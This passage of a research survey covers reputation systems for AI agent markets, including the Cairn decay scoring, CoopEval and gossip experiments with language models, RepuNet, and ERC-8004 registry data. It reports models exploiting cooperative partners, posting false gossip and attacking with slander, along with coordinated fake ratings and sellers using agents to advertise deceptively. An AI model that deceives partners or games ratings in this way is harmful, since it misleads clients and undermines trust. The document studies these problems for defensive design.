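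Forgetting can renew that doubt, but it can also let an opportunist cheat repeatedly. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market where each new buyer sees only the last few periods of a seller's conduct. A buyer who sees a recent betrayal knows that the seller is an opportunist. But the seller now wants to clear its record, so dealing with it is fairly safe for the moment. Buyers gradually trust it more, which Liu and Skrzypacz call a "reputation bubble". The buyers who can still see the betrayal profit at the expense of a later buyer who sees a clean record and cannot tell that the seller is an opportunist. The seller can then cheat the later buyer and begin again.

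Buyers also weaken the punishment for cheating if they knowingly deal with an agent while its reputation is recovering. If they gave the agent in the running example half its usual work during that time, no record would be long enough to deter it from cheating at β = 0.95, just as when half of all clients ignored records.

A central rating service can help sustain a seller's reputation by choosing what to reveal. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, models a service that sees every past signal but publishes only one of a limited set of ratings. If there is some initial chance that the seller is committed, a suitable rating system can keep the seller's expected payoff close to what a reputation for commitment would earn, whatever has happened so far. Without that initial chance, hiding information doesn't improve on what players could achieve anyway. Ekmekci also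 constructs systems that make almost all buyers better off at the seller's expense, so who benefits from the market depends partly on the rating rule.

Some forms of forgetting may not help, and a simple moving average is probably not the best rule for encouraging effort. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2018) finds that the effort-maximising rule in its model is also a weighted sum of past observations, but it needs two running components. A moving average has only one because it uses just the previous score and the newest rating.

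Long records can also lead honest experts to give bad advice to protect their reputations. An honest mechanic might recommend a cheap repair to a customer who needs a new engine, to avoid looking like someone who overcharges. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that, in markets for such advice, simple ratings with a limited memory can work better than either a full record or none.

### Cairn, a reputation service with a three-day half-life

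In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a working service that relies heavily on reputation decay. It lets AI agents look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and rate them afterwards. The researchers designed it mainly to share knowledge of what works, which is an easier goal than deterring theft.

Cairn keeps two totals for everything it rates, one of good evidence (g) and one of bad (b). A rating s between 0 and 1 adds s to g and 1 − s to b, or less if the rater has only inspected a tool without using it. Both totals halve every three days. The service then calculates

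average = (1 + g)/(2 + g + b)

confidence = (g + b)/(g + b + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × ½.

Chard and colleagues call this a time-decayed Beta model, because 1 + g and 1 + b are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.5, but its confidence of zero lets clients tell it apart from an agent with a long but mediocre record. A single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458.

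The formula gives busy agents higher scores. One that gets ten perfect ratings a day, evenly spaced, settles at a score of about 0.95. An equally good specialist that gets one a day never rises above 0.72. If the busy agent stops work, its score falls to 0.74 after nine days and 0.51 after three weeks. After about fifteen days its confidence drops below 0.3, and Cairn no longer includes it in recommendations.

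If the busy agent stole and received a rating of zero, its score would fall only from 0.95 to 0.93, because Cairn limits the effect of any single rating to protect honest agents from slander. An agent about to take a three-week break would have even less to lose, since its score will return almost to 0.5 whether it steals or not. The operator therefore faces the last-round problem before every long break, even if it intends to come back.

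Chard and colleagues tested the scoring by simulating agents that hired and rated one another, with the 3 in the confidence formula replaced by 5. They averaged the results over 100 random runs. For agents that were unreliable but rated others truthfully, final scores differed from true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Other agents worked well at first and then gave only wrong answers. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer.

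When clients chose agents with a probability proportional to their scores, a flagged agent got little work until its bad ratings faded. Clients then hired it again, and the system had to flag it again. Each cycle exposes new clients to bad work.

Detection also depended on how clients chose whom to hire. Chard and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which is 1 when the system flags every liar and nobody else. The F1 score was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with higher reputation scores, but it fell to 0.07 when they hired only agents with a reputation score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. Agents that failed this filter got no more work, so the system received no new ratings it could use to detect the bad ones. The filter may still protect clients, but it can also shut out honest agents. An agent needs the equivalent of 1.25 recent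 ratings to reach a confidence of 0.2, so a newcomer cannot qualify until a client ignores the filter and hires it.

The scores were reliable only while dishonest raters were a minority. A few agents that rated all their peers zero caused almost no false accusations, but as their number approached half the population, the system came to flag nearly all honest agents. It also detected groups of colluding agents only while they were a minority. An operator with enough false identities could therefore make the scores unreliable.

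Because Cairn's ratings fade so fast, the service needs a constant supply of new ones. Chard and colleagues therefore had a small language model rate each tool call made by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They also had a model review three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its ratings correlated strongly with a second model's (0.85) but hardly at all with the agents' popularity on the site (0.02). Three such reviews, each at half weight, can move a Cairn score by at most 0.07.

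Clients also have to check the current score, because a stored copy doesn't decay and an agent that has been idle for weeks can appear as trustworthy as on its last working day. Clients that search by task may also miss warnings in reviews. For tools and data sources with mostly good reviews, Cairn listed the right one among its top five results 72% of the time, compared with 34% for those with mostly bad reviews.

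## Experiments with language-model agents

The calculations so far assume that an agent correctly estimates what it would lose from a bad record and acts accordingly. A language model might misjudge that loss, ignore the record, or cooperate because the prompt sounds friendly. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by having models play games like the prisoner's dilemma with and without access to one another's past conduct. The broadest comparison is CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues from which the first section took its payoffs.

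### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total points. To discourage recited answers, it used neutral action labels such as A0 and A1 and never named the game, although in one sample reply Gemini recognised a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone.

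Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models play three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 points more than that number, and the other player gets 2 points less than it. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but naming 4 against a 5 brings 6, and repeated undercutting leads both players down to 2.
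- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the proceeds, without seeing the first one's choice. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10. If the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second 20. If neither cooperates, they get 4 each.

To compare the games, the researchers rescale payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the average score is the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it depends only on the first player's choice, because investing creates 20 points in total whether or not the second player shares them. A high average in this game therefore shows that first players invested, but doesn't show whether second players shared the points.

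### Records, mediators and contracts

In the baseline condition, the models play once and never meet again. CoopEval compares this with five alternatives.

Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, and the prompt lists what each of them did in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, and this continuation probability serves as the discount factor. The researchers run fifteen rounds and weight each one by the chance of reaching it, rather than ending the game at random. The first round has a weight of 1, the second 0.8, the third 0.64, and so on.

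In the reputation condition, players change partners at random in every round. The short version of the record covers only the partner's last three rounds. The extended version adds what the partner's opponents had done before meeting the partner, what those opponents' opponents had done before that, and so on, within the same three-round window. In theory the extra detail is useful because it can show whether a defection was a justified response to a known cheat.

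Three rounds of memory are enough to make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. A player gains 1 point by defecting but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points if the next three partners all defect in response.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of their mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players if the game is likely enough to continue. For the reputation mechanism, the stronger version of the proof uses Sugden's standing rule and requires an extended record with no time limit. If the record covers only a limited window, they prove only that cooperation is an equilibrium, and players might have no reason to carry out the punishments that support it.

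The last two alternatives are mediation and contracts. In mediation, each player proposes a mediator, everyone votes, and the winning mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Players propose and vote on contracts in the same way, but a contract attaches a transfer of points to each action and takes effect only if all players sign it. If a contract makes a defector give the other player 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

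Mediators and contracts require more than a record of past behavior. Someone has to carry out the mediator's plan or, for a contract, see every action and move the money. A stake with certain detection has the same requirement as a contract. These mechanisms show what reliable enforcement could achieve, but an open market may not be able to provide that enforcement.

### The results

Outside the reputation conditions, the benchmark used cross-play, in which the models played in every combination, including against copies of themselves, with three runs of each. The whole benchmark produced more than 50,000 decisions. The first table gives average scores by game, with all six models equally common.

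| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

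All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time when they played only once. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. Gemini defected with or without reasoning, although earlier studies had attributed models' lower cooperation to reasoning. Defection is the right choice for a model told to maximise its points in a single game.

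The second table breaks the averages down by model. These are each model's own earnings, so a high score can come from cooperating with good partners or from exploiting generous ones.

| Model | None | Repetition | Short record | Extended record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
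| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o falls below zero in the first column because the others took advantage of its cooperation. The Gemini models score above 1 under contracts because they collected payments from other players, while Claude lost points by being too generous to models that sometimes defected.

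In a real market the six models would not stay equally common, because operators would switch to whichever earned more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. The models start with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps the simulation increases the shares of those that do well against the current mix and reduces the rest. With their settings, a model that earns 0.1 points more than a rival grows about 1% faster per step, so the rival almost disappears if the advantage lasts.

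Without a mechanism, this selection eliminates GPT-4o, and the average score falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition the average score rises from 0.59 to 0.99, and under mediation and contracts it reaches almost 1. Models that cooperate with one another take over because they earn more than models that don't. The same simulation could not be run for reputation, because each player meets a changing mix of partners and has no separate payoff against each model. Selection might improve the reputation results too, but nobody has shown this.

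### Reputation lags behind repetition

Average scores fell by roughly half when agents played strangers and saw their records instead of playing a fixed partner. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation gave no visible benefit over playing once. Tewolde and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity. But that experiment studied people who pass on help after receiving it, which is different from rewarding a stranger's good record.

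Part of the damage occurs in the first round, before any records exist. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in that round. Across the games, models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against anyone who had defected in the previous round. If most players start by defecting and everyone punishes defectors, nearly all records soon look bad.

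In the reputation condition, models surprisingly cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. But only first-round partners had no history. By later rounds, a model has met some defectors and probably has defections on its own record, so these experiences, rather than its partner's good record, may explain why it cooperates less. Researchers could test this by introducing a newcomer halfway through a game and seeing whether the others treat it better than an established cooperator.

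### Longer records and longer games

The researchers also varied the length of the record and the continuation probability, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows their average payoffs converted into shares of cooperative choices, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily, as described above.

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Repetition | Short record | Extended record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
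| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude from their main runs that extra information about a partner's past does more harm than good. The extended record scored lower than the short one in all four games, but the gap was large only in the trust game. Across the five settings in this table, both records average about 44%. The evidence that the extended record did not help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

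Showing two rounds instead of three raised cooperation with either kind of record, which fits the researchers' suspicion that models handle long histories poorly. But cooperation was no lower with four rounds than with three. The figures in the repetition column differ by up to nine percentage points with no clear pattern, which gives an idea of how much these results vary by chance. Several differences between the reputation results are no larger than that.

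The fall from 54% to 32% in the short-record column is harder to attribute to chance. Cooperation fell as the probability of future rounds rose, even though a higher probability should make a good reputation more valuable. The theory implies only that cooperation is possible once the probability is high enough, and all three values meet that condition, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation to fall.

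The benchmark's scoring method may explain some of this. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7, but only about a third at 0.9. If models start out fairly cooperative and then cooperate less, the lower probability produces a higher score even when their behavior is the same at both. For example, if players cooperated 70% of the time in the first three rounds and 20% of the time afterwards, their weighted cooperation rate would be 53% at 0.7 and 37% at 0.9. That difference is most of the observed fall, but the 70% and 20% are invented, so the example shows only that this explanation is possible. Cooperation rates for each round would show whether it is correct.

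### Weak reasoning, hard-to-read records or doubt about others

Poor reasoning does not seem to fully explain why reputation did badly, because the stronger models did not clearly cope better with it. Gemini was among the best under repetition and mediation but earned the least of all the models with either kind of record, whether or not it could reason first. Weak reasoning does seem to matter in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even with a fixed partner. It explains less in the prisoner's dilemma, where the six models together cooperated 77% of the time under repetition but only 41% with the short record.

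The presentation of the records is a more likely cause. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract states exactly how the incentives have changed, whereas an agent given a record has to work out what past behaviour predicts and how to respond. The extended record is especially awkward because it is a nested list of matches. It also leaves out anything older than three rounds, so an agent can't always tell who deserves good standing under Sugden's rule.

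GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written explanations into 15 categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do in 58% of explanations, far more than under any other mechanism. Reciprocity did not appear as a reason. A model's explanation may not reveal what drove its choice, but doubt about the other players was reasonable in this case.

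In the prisoner's dilemma, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 from each later partner who cooperates in return. The cooperative move stays visible for three rounds, which are worth 1.95 rounds after discounting. The player therefore gains overall only if the move raises each of those partners' chances of cooperating by about 26 percentage points, because 1/(2 × 1.95) = 0.256. An agent that doubts whether others read records in this way is right to defect. With a fixed partner, it can learn how that partner responds within a few rounds, but under reputation it has to guess how a series of strangers will react.

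How a record is presented is therefore closely linked to doubt about it. Tewolde and colleagues note that the benchmark gave agents no way to agree on what a record should mean, and that other ways of implementing reputation might rank higher. One test would be to replace the history with a single label, such as good or bad standing, and tell every agent the rule for assigning it. Tewolde and colleagues leave such explicit norms to future work, but another group has tried something similar.

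### Gossip among copies of one model

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the record with public gossip. In their main experiment, nine agents play a donation game in which a donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 5. Each of the 36 pairs meets only once, so a recipient can never repay a donor directly. The recipient then posts a message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. All agents can read every earlier message. In a comparison condition, nobody posts messages.

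Donors and recipients swap roles at their next meeting, so an agent that helps now can expect help then. Its payoffs run −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, which makes helping worthwhile at any discount factor of at least 1/5. The prompt sets the discount factor at 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. Each game had nine agents, all running on the same model. The table gives the share of donors who helped, averaged over five runs. In the "open-ended" columns, the prompt describes a game that continues indefinitely, although the researchers stop it after 36 rounds. In the last column, the prompt describes a game of exactly 36 rounds.

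| Model | No gossip, open-ended | Gossip, open-ended | Gossip, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

In the open-ended game, removing gossip reduces average cooperation from 86% to about 6%. In a second experiment, five agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the same cost and benefit and always meet new partners. The effect is smaller there, as cooperation averages 65% with gossip and 12% without. LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation rate drops from 94% in the donation game to 17% in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that cooperates in one game may not cooperate in another.

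These figures are much better than the reputation results in CoopEval, but the two studies differ in several ways. Helping yields five times what the helper gives up in the gossip experiments, but only twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. The stated future is also much longer in the gossip experiments. Most importantly, each gossip game uses copies of one model, which probably interpret messages in the same way, whereas CoopEval mixes models that may not. An open market would be more like CoopEval in this respect.

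Gossip supplies a judgement as well as facts. To test how much this adds, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when nobody had told the agents what the digits meant. Even when the digits had an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A shared convention helps, as the discussion of CoopEval suggests, but a good-or-bad label may not be enough for every model.

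Some of the gossip was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised an agent for cooperating when that agent had just defected, and Qwen3-235B condemned a cooperator as a defector. Cooperation still stayed high in most populations. The researchers also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting.

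In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues analyse, what a recipient says about a donor doesn't affect the recipient's own later payoffs, so the recipient loses nothing by telling the truth. Real reviewers may have stronger reasons to lie, for example when an agent reviews a competitor or a supplier pays it for praise.

### Incentives or wording

Enabling gossip changes the prompt as well as the incentives. Donors read that a permanent public message may affect how others treat them, and recipients read an invitation to praise or criticise. A model might cooperate because this language resembles instruction in good behaviour, even if it gains nothing by cooperating.

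The fixed-length condition helps separate these explanations because it keeps the gossip and its language but removes the incentive to cooperate. Everyone knows which round is last, so a self-interested agent should defect throughout. Six of the eight models almost always defected, although most of them had cooperated readily when the game seemed open-ended. GPT-4o Mini's behavior hardly changed, and LLaMA 4 Maverick still cooperated more than half the time. These two models seem to respond at least partly to the wording. Someone who tested a market's reputation system only on GPT-4o Mini would conclude that it worked well, even when agents had nothing to gain from a good reputation.

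Models could also pass this test by reproducing memorized textbook advice to defect in games of known length. Memorization does not as easily explain why cooperation generally rose with the stated discount factor, especially among the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. This is the opposite of the puzzling trend in CoopEval. One possible reason for the difference is that they count every round equally, so a higher discount factor does not change how much the early rounds contribute.

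In sample explanations, DeepSeek's reasoning mode compared the 1 point it would save by defecting with the 5 it would lose whenever a future donor refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's explanation for defecting was that present actions could not bring later rewards, although its prompt had described the public messages. In this case, weak reasoning does seem to be the problem.

Neither study told its agents to cooperate. CoopEval gives the same instruction to maximise points in every condition, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.32 with a short record cannot come from a change in the stated goal. Zhu and colleagues tell agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to ask themselves whether a different move would bring a higher payoff. The results are therefore good evidence about incentives, but less useful for predicting how agents will behave when a company deploys them with instructions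 to be helpful, polite or fast. Such an agent might be honest without any reputation system, or might never consider how its conduct affects its future payoffs.

Earlier work separated the two influences less clearly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a donor game in which they saw information about their partners' recent conduct. Tewolde and colleagues note that each model met only copies of itself. Zhu and colleagues add that the game had a known end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Cooperation under those conditions was therefore not a correct response to self-interest, though it may have had other causes.

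Models may also react to a signal without checking whether it carries any information. Tewolde describes a follow-up study in which agents received a score for how similar their partner was to them. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or from random numbers. If agents treat reputation scores the same way, they could trust an official-looking score even when it is meaningless.

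### Choosing partners and backing claims with money

Agents in CoopEval have to play whomever they meet. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents drop partners in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). In their system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a short written assessment of every peer it knows about, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how it thinks others see it. It updates these after each meeting. An agent that is pleased or displeased with a partner can gossip about that partner to others. Each agent then decides whom it is willing to meet again. It can form a new link only with an agent it has dealt with directly, but gossip alone can lead it to cut an existing one.

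The language model, rather than a fixed formula, writes the assessments, chooses the scores and decides which links to keep. Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a game about contributing to a shared resource and an investment game. Cooperation lasted in all three with RepuNet, but without it agents exploited one another until cooperation broke down. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off defectors. They also preferred to spread good news about others, whereas people tend to prefer bad news. Removing any single part of the system reduced cooperation, and in some cases cooperation collapsed.

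To punish a cheat in CoopEval, an agent has to defect, and the defection then appears on its own record. An agent in RepuNet can instead refuse to deal with the cheat again, as traders in the law merchant model could, without doing anything that looks like cheating. The cheat also loses all future meetings with that agent, which is a heavier penalty than a single refusal to cooperate.

It is less clear how RepuNet would work among purely selfish agents. Its agents have written personalities that influence how they judge themselves and whether they gossip, and Zhu and colleagues object that the experiments include altruistic agents from the start. The system also repeatedly prompts agents to reflect on how others see them, which could encourage good behaviour even if no partner ever left. Tests that removed one part of the system at a time show that the parts matter, but measuring how much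 of the effect comes from lost business would require keeping the prompts about reputation while stopping agents from acting on reputations.

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a fourth experiment, based on the assumption that ratings alone will fail. Fraudulent sellers can use AI agents on shopping platforms to advertise products as better than they are. They can also use bots and fake accounts to improve their ratings, so a buyer may learn little from those ratings. The paper proposes staked claims, in which a seller puts money behind what an advertisement promises. Staked claims limited deception in the experiment, which had 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales.

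The stake is tied to a particular promise, so it can deter a seller whose ratings are fake or who has no ratings yet. Because the experiment tests the stake, it does not show how much deception reputation would have prevented. It also used human participants, so it is better evidence about the market rule than about how language models respond to the threat of losing money.

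## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry in use

In these experiments, the researchers decided who could take part and who could comment on whom. ERC-8004 is a public registry in which anyone can list an AI agent and almost anyone can rate one. De Rossi and colleagues at the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025 as a standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can also run programs called smart contracts. The first registry contracts went live on 29 January 2026, and copies on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, followed within a week. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used the registry on all three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

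### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The agent's owner writes this file, which describes what the agent does and how to reach it. De Rossi and colleagues warn that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises.

The reputation registry stores each rating as a number with up to two tags that name what it measures, such as uptime or quality. A rating may also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. A client can withdraw a rating but can't erase it. Anyone can reply to a rating, for example to show that the agent paid a refund.

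The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own stake at risk, or check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of this registry on the three blockchains during their study. Yulin Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because it held almost no data.

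In an earlier version of the standard, an agent had to authorise each client before that client could rate it. This tied ratings to jobs the agent had accepted, but an agent could have withheld permission from clients who seemed likely to complain. The contracts now in use don't require authorisation, so any account can rate any agent, even one it has never dealt with. Only the accounts registered as the agent's owner or manager are barred, and an operator can get round that by using another account.

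The standard does not define a common score. Whoever reads the ratings chooses which raters and tags to include, and the contract returns a plain average. Ratings may be in stars, percentages, response times or dollars. Those tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but about a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Quicknode (2026), which runs a search site for the registry, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 whose tags look like scores. Two sites can therefore show different averages for the same agent.

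The standard also leaves payment to other protocols, and slashing to whoever designs a validation scheme. With the registry alone, the stake in the deterrence condition is zero, so a cheat can lose only future business.

### One job, from search to rating

Suppose a client wants an agent to convert 70 units of one currency into another for a fee of 6. The client searches the registry, reads the agent's file and checks its ratings. The client can then pay the agent directly or lock the fee in escrow.

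Direct payments can use x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 and named after the web's "402 Payment Required" status code. The client's software requests a service, and the server replies with a price. The client resends the request with a signed payment, which an intermediary checks and settles, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The agent receives the money at once. If it then does nothing, the client can leave a bad rating, but none of these steps returns the payment. This may be acceptable for the small, frequent purchases x402 is meant for.

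For escrow, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a draft standard in February 2026. A job goes through these steps:

1. The client creates the job and names an agent, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The two sides agree on a fee, and the client locks it in the contract.
3. The agent submits its work.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the contract pays the agent, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client.
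5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

An agent that does no work now earns nothing, unless the evaluator approves the job anyway. But the escrow protects only the fee. In an example extension of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, the agent converts currency for a client. It receives the client's 70 as soon as the client funds the job, and must deposit the converted money before it can submit the work. An agent can therefore keep the 70 and never submit. The client gets back the fee of 6 but loses the 70. Because the core standard requires no stake from the agent, the agent gains 64 by stealing the 70 and forgoing the fee, as in the running example.

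Escrow also gives the client a chance to cheat. A client can act as its own evaluator, so it could reject good work, take the refund and keep the result. An independent evaluator prevents this, but if the evaluator misses the deadline, an agent that delivered on time still goes unpaid.

Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each job's outcome in ERC-8004. A completed job would count in the agent's favour, a rejected one would count against it or not at all, and an expired one might count slightly against whichever side caused the delay. An optional add-on could stop clients from hiring agents whose score is below a minimum. The table shows what an agent would lose at each stage if nobody added a stake.

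| Misconduct | What the agent loses |
|---|---|
| Advertising abilities it lacks | Future business, if clients notice and say so |
| Taking a direct payment and doing no work | Future business, if later clients believe the rating |
| Doing no work on an escrowed job | The fee, and possibly future business |
| Keeping money the client supplied for the job | The fee, and possibly future business |
| Rating itself through another account | A transaction fee |

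### Who uses the registry

By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings between them. Xiong and colleagues give these figures for each:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
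| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents have never had a registration file, and the largest 1% of owners hold 58.5% of the agents. Some of these owners are platforms that register agents in bulk and pass them on to users, so concentrated ownership isn't necessarily a sign of fraud.

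More recent counts are much higher. ASPERN, a company that sells data on AI agents and automated investment, reported 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings on its site around 1 December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 217,859, or 92%, had only one rater. ASPERN also tried to contact 2,088 of the computers that host agents, and 279 responded successfully.

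These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. On 21 October, ASPERN reported 941,317 registrations, with ten addresses responsible for 42% of ratings. By the later date, its all-time total for payments between agents had fallen from $1.0 million to $170,215, which can only happen if the method or coverage changed. The fall from 42% to 34% therefore doesn't show that ratings became less concentrated. ASPERN also covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did. In both sources, though, a small number of accounts wrote a large share of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote all the ratings, an average of 387 each.

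Few of the raters seem to be agents. An analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary accounts write most of the feedback and agents rarely rate one another. The Sybil-resistant scores described earlier need a chain of trust from the client to the agent, so the sparse network limits them.

### What a good score tells a client

A few accounts could write many honest ratings. Some of the common tags on Ethereum, such as "liveness" and "reachability", suggest automatic monitoring, and a service that tests thousands of agents every day would soon be among the top ten raters. Its ratings would help a client avoid agents that don't respond, but they wouldn't show whether an agent that does respond has ever kept a client's money.

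Xiong and colleagues flag raters as coordinated when the first money in their accounts came from the same source. This doesn't prove common control, since two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. Coordination is more plausible because the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, using the same few scores and tags. The researchers also found accounts that rated the same agent repeatedly, in one case 1,181 times.

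Manipulation can inflate an agent's own score or damage a competitor's. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Removing the flagged ratings would leave most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score.

Proof of payment would help distinguish customers from other raters, but hardly any ratings include it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of raters had made any payment of the kind x402 uses, to any recipient. Some of the others may have paid in another way, but none could have paid through x402 in the currency the study tracked.

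When an agent has a single rater and there is no proof of payment, a client can't tell whether the rating came from a satisfied customer or the agent's own operator. Suppose half of all agents are honest, 90% of the honest ones get a good first rating, and every dishonest one writes itself a good rating. One good rating should then lower a client's estimate that the agent is honest from 50% to 47%. The share of dishonest agents is invented, but a good rating would lower the estimate for any share, as long as dishonest agents get good ratings more reliably than honest ones do.

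On Base, pushing a typical agent's average rating above 90 out of 100 would cost about a quarter of a cent. The median agent in the study's payment data had received $0.70, so manipulation is cheap even compared with the small sums agents receive. These small sums also leave most agents with little to steal, so the registry has hardly been tested where cheating could bring in a lot of money. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

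If clients learn to ignore scores, the registry will have little effect on theft even if every victim reports it.

### Paying for honest ratings

Victims of theft have little reason to report it. A client rates an agent after the job is over, and must spend some effort and pay a transaction fee to write a rating that benefits later clients. An agent may also offer a refund in return for silence. In the law merchant model, victims complain because they receive damages, but ERC-8004 does not compensate them.

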